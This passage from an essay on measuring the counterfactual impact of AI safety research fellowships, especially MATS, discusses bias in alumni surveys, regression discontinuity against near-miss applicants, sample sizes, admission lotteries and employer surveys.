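Fellows also tend to be highly educated, but this may improve their estimates less than one would expect. Mueller and Gaus found no sign that better-educated viewers estimated their counterfactuals more accurately, although their data could not rule out a sizable difference.

In other ways, fellows are in a worse position than JTPA participants. People often apply for a fellowship when they are already trying to change careers, so they would probably be more involved in AI safety a year later even if the program did nothing. This resembles the dip in earnings before job training. Fellows also usually answer surveys from the program's own organizers, whereas JTPA participants answered one for a national evaluation.

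We can't apply the numbers from job training to fellowships. The habit of judging a program by before-and-after change seems much more likely to apply, because very different groups of people have it and fellows have the same reason to rely on it.

### Working back from a reported share

Suppose a program asks its alumni in AI safety whether they would be there without it. The share who say they would not depends on the truth and on two kinds of error:

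q = πs + (1 − π)f

Here π is the true share of alumni who would not be in the field without the program, s is the proportion of those alumni who say so, f is the proportion of the other alumni who wrongly say the same, and q is the share that the program reports.

Suppose 100 alumni are in the field, with π = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The program made the difference for 20 of them, of whom 18 say so. The other 80 would be in the field anyway, but 24 of them also credit the program. The program therefore reports that it made the difference for (18 + 24)/100 = 42% of alumni, about twice the true share. Most of the error comes from f, because f applies to 80 people and s to only 20.

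Rearranging the formula gives π = (q − f)/(s − f), as long as s and f differ. But the program knows only q. Very different true shares can produce the same 42%:

| Proportion of true cases who say so (s) | Proportion of other alumni who wrongly say so (f) | True share (π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 70% |

In the last row, 28 of the 70 people who needed the program do not credit it, perhaps because they never heard about a mentor's recommendation. If s and f are equal, the answers carry no information about π. A larger survey would not help, because it would only measure the 42% more precisely.

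A program also can't take values from job training. If JTPA got 3% of its participants a job, all of them said it had helped, and 65% of participants overall said the same, then f would be (0.65 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 64%. But this calculation counts everyone whom JTPA helped in some other way as mistaken, while under the rival explanation they were right to say it had helped.

Comparisons between cohorts are somewhat safer. If s and f stay at 0.9 and 0.3 while the true share rises from 20% to 40%, the reported share rises from 42% to 54%, which is the right direction but a rise of 12 points instead of 20. The reported share could also rise when nothing has improved, for example if alumni learn that the program's funding is at risk and answer more generously.

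With a good comparison group, a program could estimate π without relying on alumni's answers. If it did this for two cohorts with different true shares, it could solve for s and f and use them to correct later surveys, provided that alumni kept making errors at the same rates.

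## Comparisons that rely less on alumni's own judgment

### Repairing the survey

Programs can avoid recall bias by asking people about their plans before the program begins. An application form could ask for the percent chance that the applicant will be working full-time on AI safety in eighteen months if she doesn't get a place. The people who choose the fellows should not see the answer, so that applicants have less reason to exaggerate.

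Organizers can then check these forecasts against what happens to rejected applicants. Suppose rejected applicants put their chances at 40% on average, but 55% of them are in the field eighteen months later. Their forecasts were 15 points too low. If fellows had put their chances at 50%, organizers could estimate that 65% of them would have entered the field anyway. This assumes that fellows and rejected applicants misjudge their prospects in the same way.

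Surveys after the program can ask for numerical probabilities to avoid the vagueness of "possibly" and "probably". In *We grew ~10x last year*, an update on its careers advice, Probably Good (2026) describes asking people how likely they would have been to change careers without its services. But giving numbers doesn't make alumni better at judging a program's effect. The winners of McKenzie's business competition gave percentages and still overestimated how much the prize had helped them.

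Smith and colleagues suggest asking respondents about other people rather than themselves. In a version for fellowships, an alumna would imagine 100 people like her who were accepted to the program before it was unexpectedly canceled. She would then estimate how many of them now work in AI safety, defined as at least 35 hours a week in each of the last four weeks. She doesn't have to say whether she needed the program, which should reduce social-desirability bias. But she still has to know what happens to people like her who don't do a fellowship. Smith and colleagues' three experiments also did not test this wording.

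Organizers can ask about several dates to separate entry from acceleration. Suppose that alumni who have been in the field for three years put their chance of being there without the program at 20% after six months, 50% after eighteen months and 80% after three years. By their account, 80% of them would not have been in the field at six months without the program, and 20% would still be outside it at three years. The difference, 60%, would have entered between those dates, so the program accelerated their entry. These answers are still guesses about what would have happened without the program.

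An outside surveyor can reduce flattery by promising alumni that the organizers will see only totals. The surveyor can still match each person's answers to their application, which an anonymous survey would not allow. The promise doesn't correct for alumni who honestly misjudge the program's effect.

Programs should also publish their outcome definitions before collecting data, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. The choice of definition matters a lot, as the four conversion rates for AI Safety Camp showed. Announcing the study in advance would also make it harder for a program to bury a bad result. Both steps guard against selective reporting, but they don't make the alumni's answers more accurate.

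### Comparing fellows with near misses

MATS says that its alumni's views of how the program affected them are subjective, not a controlled estimate. The alternative is to look at what happened to similar people who did not attend.

In 2026, an evaluation specialist proposed comparing fellows with rejected applicants who scored close to the admission threshold. The main outcome would be whether a person works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. Programs already have the scores, and many people's careers are visible on LinkedIn, so a program could study past cohorts without surveying anyone.

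Comparing applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff relies on selection being imprecise. If a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, an applicant with 71 is probably not much better than one with 69, and a different reviewer might have reversed their scores. One senior AI safety researcher compared first impressions of 60 junior researchers with later assessments on a ten-point scale. The average barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two strongest performers had initially seemed below average.

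In the simplest version, an evaluator compares the share of each group that is in the field. Suppose 65% of the fellows, who scored 70 to 80 as applicants, are in the field, compared with 45% of the applicants who scored 60 to 70. Some of that 20-percentage-point gap may reflect ability, since the fellows scored about ten points higher on average.

Regression discontinuity tries to remove that part by estimating the gap exactly at the cutoff. The evaluator plots the share of people in the field against their scores and fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. She then extends both lines to the cutoff and measures the jump between them:

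τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

X is an applicant's score, c is the cutoff, and Y is 1 if the applicant is in the field and 0 otherwise. E[Y | X = x] is the share of applicants with score x who are in the field. The formula is the value this share approaches as scores fall toward the cutoff, minus the value it approaches as scores rise toward the cutoff.

Suppose that in the example the share rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, among both fellows and rejected applicants. The line for fellows then falls from 65% at a score of 75 to 60% at the cutoff, and the line for rejected applicants rises from 45% at a score of 65 to 50% at the cutoff. The jump is 10 points, so half of the original 20-point gap came from differences between the applicants.

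The jump measures the program's effect only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If reviewers raised their favorite applicants' scores from 69 to 71, the people just above the cutoff would differ from those just below it. An evaluator can check whether something the program could not have affected, such as earlier publications, also jumps there.

### What research grants show

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. The funder used a hard cutoff, so the researchers could compare the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers. Of these winners, 26% later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of the losers. By 2018, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors. But there was no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, so the grant seems to have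 helped people's careers without measurably improving their research.

Only 40% of losers applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59% of winners, and this difference accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in later grants. If rejection similarly discourages near-miss fellowship applicants from pursuing AI safety, the gap between them and fellows will include the harm done by rejecting them, and the comparison will overstate what the program adds to the field.

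A later replication covered 14 grant programs in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant received later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants rather than from the grants. A fellowship that compared all its alumni with all its rejected applicants could greatly overstate its effect in the same way.

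### Applying this to MATS

MATS has no single cutoff for admission. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* describes how the program selected its summer 2026 cohort from about 2,200 applicants. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For empirical research, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so reached the last stage, where they applied to individual mentors. Each mentor ranked their own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

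The cutoff for reaching the last stage is probably of little use to an evaluator. Few of the people just above it are likely to have received an offer, so crossing it would barely have changed their chance of becoming fellows. The standard solution, a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in participation, but it still requires a detectable jump in outcomes. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of joining MATS by 5 percentage points, and joining raised the chance of working in the field by 20 points, the share in the field would jump by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, far too small to detect. MATS also gives a count of 1,059 last-stage applicants elsewhere in the same analysis, so it isn't clear how strictly it applied the cutoff.

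The evaluator could instead compare the last person on each mentor's list who got an offer with the first who didn't. But with about 120 offers and 100 mentors, the last person to get an offer was often the mentor's first choice, who may have been much better than the runner-up. Some runners-up also got in through another mentor. Leaving them out would remove some of the strongest near misses and make MATS look more effective than it is, so the evaluator would need the fuzzy method here too.

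MATS first reviewed applications centrally in 2026, so earlier cohorts have no common score. For those cohorts, MATS could still use any rankings its mentors kept.

### How many people a comparison needs

In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of fellows and near-miss applicants in the field. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. A regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people if scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, because the end of a fitted line is harder to estimate than an average.

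| Fellows in the field | Near misses in the field | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 95 | 380 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 | 6,120 |

MATS is larger than most other programs, and 108 people accepted an offer from it in 2026. Even if all of them had been close to a cutoff, MATS could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, and only with the simple comparison.

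Programs could get around this by pooling their data. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a fifth of them were near a cutoff, a simple comparison could detect a 10-point difference. But the result would be an average across programs, so funders couldn't learn from it which programs work.

A small study can easily be misread as showing that a program doesn't work. If 60% of 95 fellows and 60% of 95 near-miss applicants were in the field, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −14 to +14 points. A 20-point effect would be unlikely, but a 10-point effect would still be quite possible.

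### Following rejected applicants

Near-miss applicants often have other options, including other fellowships. Suppose 60% of people enter the field if they do a fellowship and 40% if they don't, and 30% of near-miss applicants find an equally good program elsewhere. Then 46% of the near-miss applicants enter the field, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Detecting a 14-point gap takes about 196 people per group, twice as many as a 20-point gap. As with alumni surveys, the result for one program understates what fellowships achieve together.

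Using applicants' data also raises a question of consent, because they gave it for an admission decision and not for a study of their careers. The 2026 proposal recommends either getting new consent or documenting why the program has a legitimate interest in using the data. Analysts would work without names and report nothing about individuals. Future applicants could consent by ticking a box. Asking past applicants would bring back non-response bias, because those still interested in AI safety are probably more likely to agree.

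Programs also tend to know more about their alumni than about the people they turned away. An evaluator who counts everyone she can't find as outside the field will therefore overestimate the program's effect. Paying rejected applicants to answer a short survey would help, and paying 95 of them $50 each would cost $4,750.

### Admission by lottery

A lottery would make the two groups comparable without any assumptions about scores. A program could choose 200 applicants it would be happy to admit, admit 100 of them at random, and track all 200.

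The business competition mentioned earlier is a precedent. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, reports that a random draw assigned $34 million in grants to applicants in Nigeria. Surveys over five years showed that winners were more likely to start a firm and keep it going, and had higher sales, profits and employment. An earlier version of the study, McKenzie (2015), found that among people who submitted full business plans, characteristics of the person, business and plan poorly predicted who would grow fastest or benefit most. If this also holds for fellowship finalists, choosing among them at random would be only slightly worse than choosing based on their applications.

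People who lose a lottery may still become discouraged, and winners may try harder because they feel well treated. *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments* (Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald, 2017) analyzes both reactions theoretically and concludes that open, credible randomization produces less bias than less transparent procedures but doesn't eliminate it.

A program could also give applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they had qualified for it. This would be fairer to them, but if employers value the certificate as much as the fellowship itself, the experiment would no longer measure the effect of the credential, only that of the training and contacts.

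Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, objects that mentors choose the fellows. Mentors volunteer their time, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them take anyone else, and good mentors are harder to find than good fellows.

As a compromise, each mentor could name two applicants they would gladly accept, and MATS could pick one at random. With 100 mentors, this would give 100 people in each group, just enough to detect a 20-point difference. About half of the mentors would get their second choice, and some might refuse to take part.

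### Asking employers

Employers are better placed than alumni to judge whether somebody equally good would have taken an alumna's job, which neither a lottery nor a near-miss comparison shows. When an organization hires an alumna, the program could ask the hiring manager who else was in the final round and what the organization would have done if she had not applied.

Programs rarely ask employers how good their other candidates were. The careers organization 80,000 Hours came close when it reported that 15 of its headhunting placements involved a candidate the employer was not otherwise considering, but that figure doesn't show how good the other candidates were.

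Hiring managers also have to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and they may underrate the runner-up to justify their choice. But they have at least interviewed the runner-up. Programs can check the managers' answers against how long similar jobs stay vacant and how often employers have to advertise them again. Finding out whether the runner-up took another safety job would be much harder.

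Employers could also help measure a benefit that comparisons of alumni's careers miss. A fellowship screens people, which saves employers time even if the same people would have found jobs in the field anyway. Hiring managers could estimate how much time and money they would have spent finding the same person themselves.

### Whether the comparisons are worth running

Some people who run fellowships care mainly about a few exceptional participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants to ML4Good and other AI safety programs expects that the best three people in a group of fifteen will often have more impact than the other twelve combined. We would learn almost nothing about those three by studying people near the admissions cutoff.

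The specialist behind the 2026 proposal replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make the biggest difference to borderline applicants. This is plausible for entry, but a fellowship could still help an exceptional person found an organization or start years earlier. A near-miss study is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist. A lottery could include exceptional applicants, but so few that chance would largely determine the result.

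Kidd also argues that MATS exists mainly to accelerate people, not to convert them. Training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. In his view, the alternative for many fellows is to move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He adds that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option. Their decision to attend shows that they preferred MATS to their other options, but not how much sooner it got them into the field.

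Near-miss comparisons can measure acceleration if evaluators record when each person got their first full-time safety job. If more fellows than near-miss applicants have such jobs after six months, but the applicants have caught up after three years, the program mostly helped people get these jobs sooner. If the gap remains, the program brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field for at least three years. Checking only at eighteen months would not distinguish the two.

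Another objection is that the results would come too late. Kidd thinks human-level AI is probably only a few years away, and says MATS's most important outcomes, such as new organizations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. He worries that a lottery would waste top mentors' time in the meantime. This is a serious argument against a lottery. But a study of past cohorts would not change who gets in, and many of the applicants to those cohorts were rejected more than 18 months ago.

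Short timelines also make it worse to waste mentors' time. Kidd himself has suggested that MATS might be doing harm by selecting fellows poorly, and that a panel of experts could give faster feedback by judging fellows' research at the end of the program. The panel's judgments could help MATS choose better fellows, but they wouldn't show what the fellows would have achieved elsewhere.

Funders may already know more than they publish. Kidd argues that Coefficient Giving, which has studied MATS in detail, may be better at evaluating it than an outsider who doesn't understand AI safety strategy. He later clarified that he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but thinks such a team would be hard to hire.

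Outsiders can't check an unpublished evaluation. Asya's public case for Coefficient Giving's grants rests on first-principles arguments, surveys and conversations with people in the field, so it shares many of the weaknesses of alumni surveys. An evaluator needs strategic expertise to judge how valuable a fellow's research is, but not to find out whether fellows are more likely than near-miss applicants to be working in AI safety eighteen months later.
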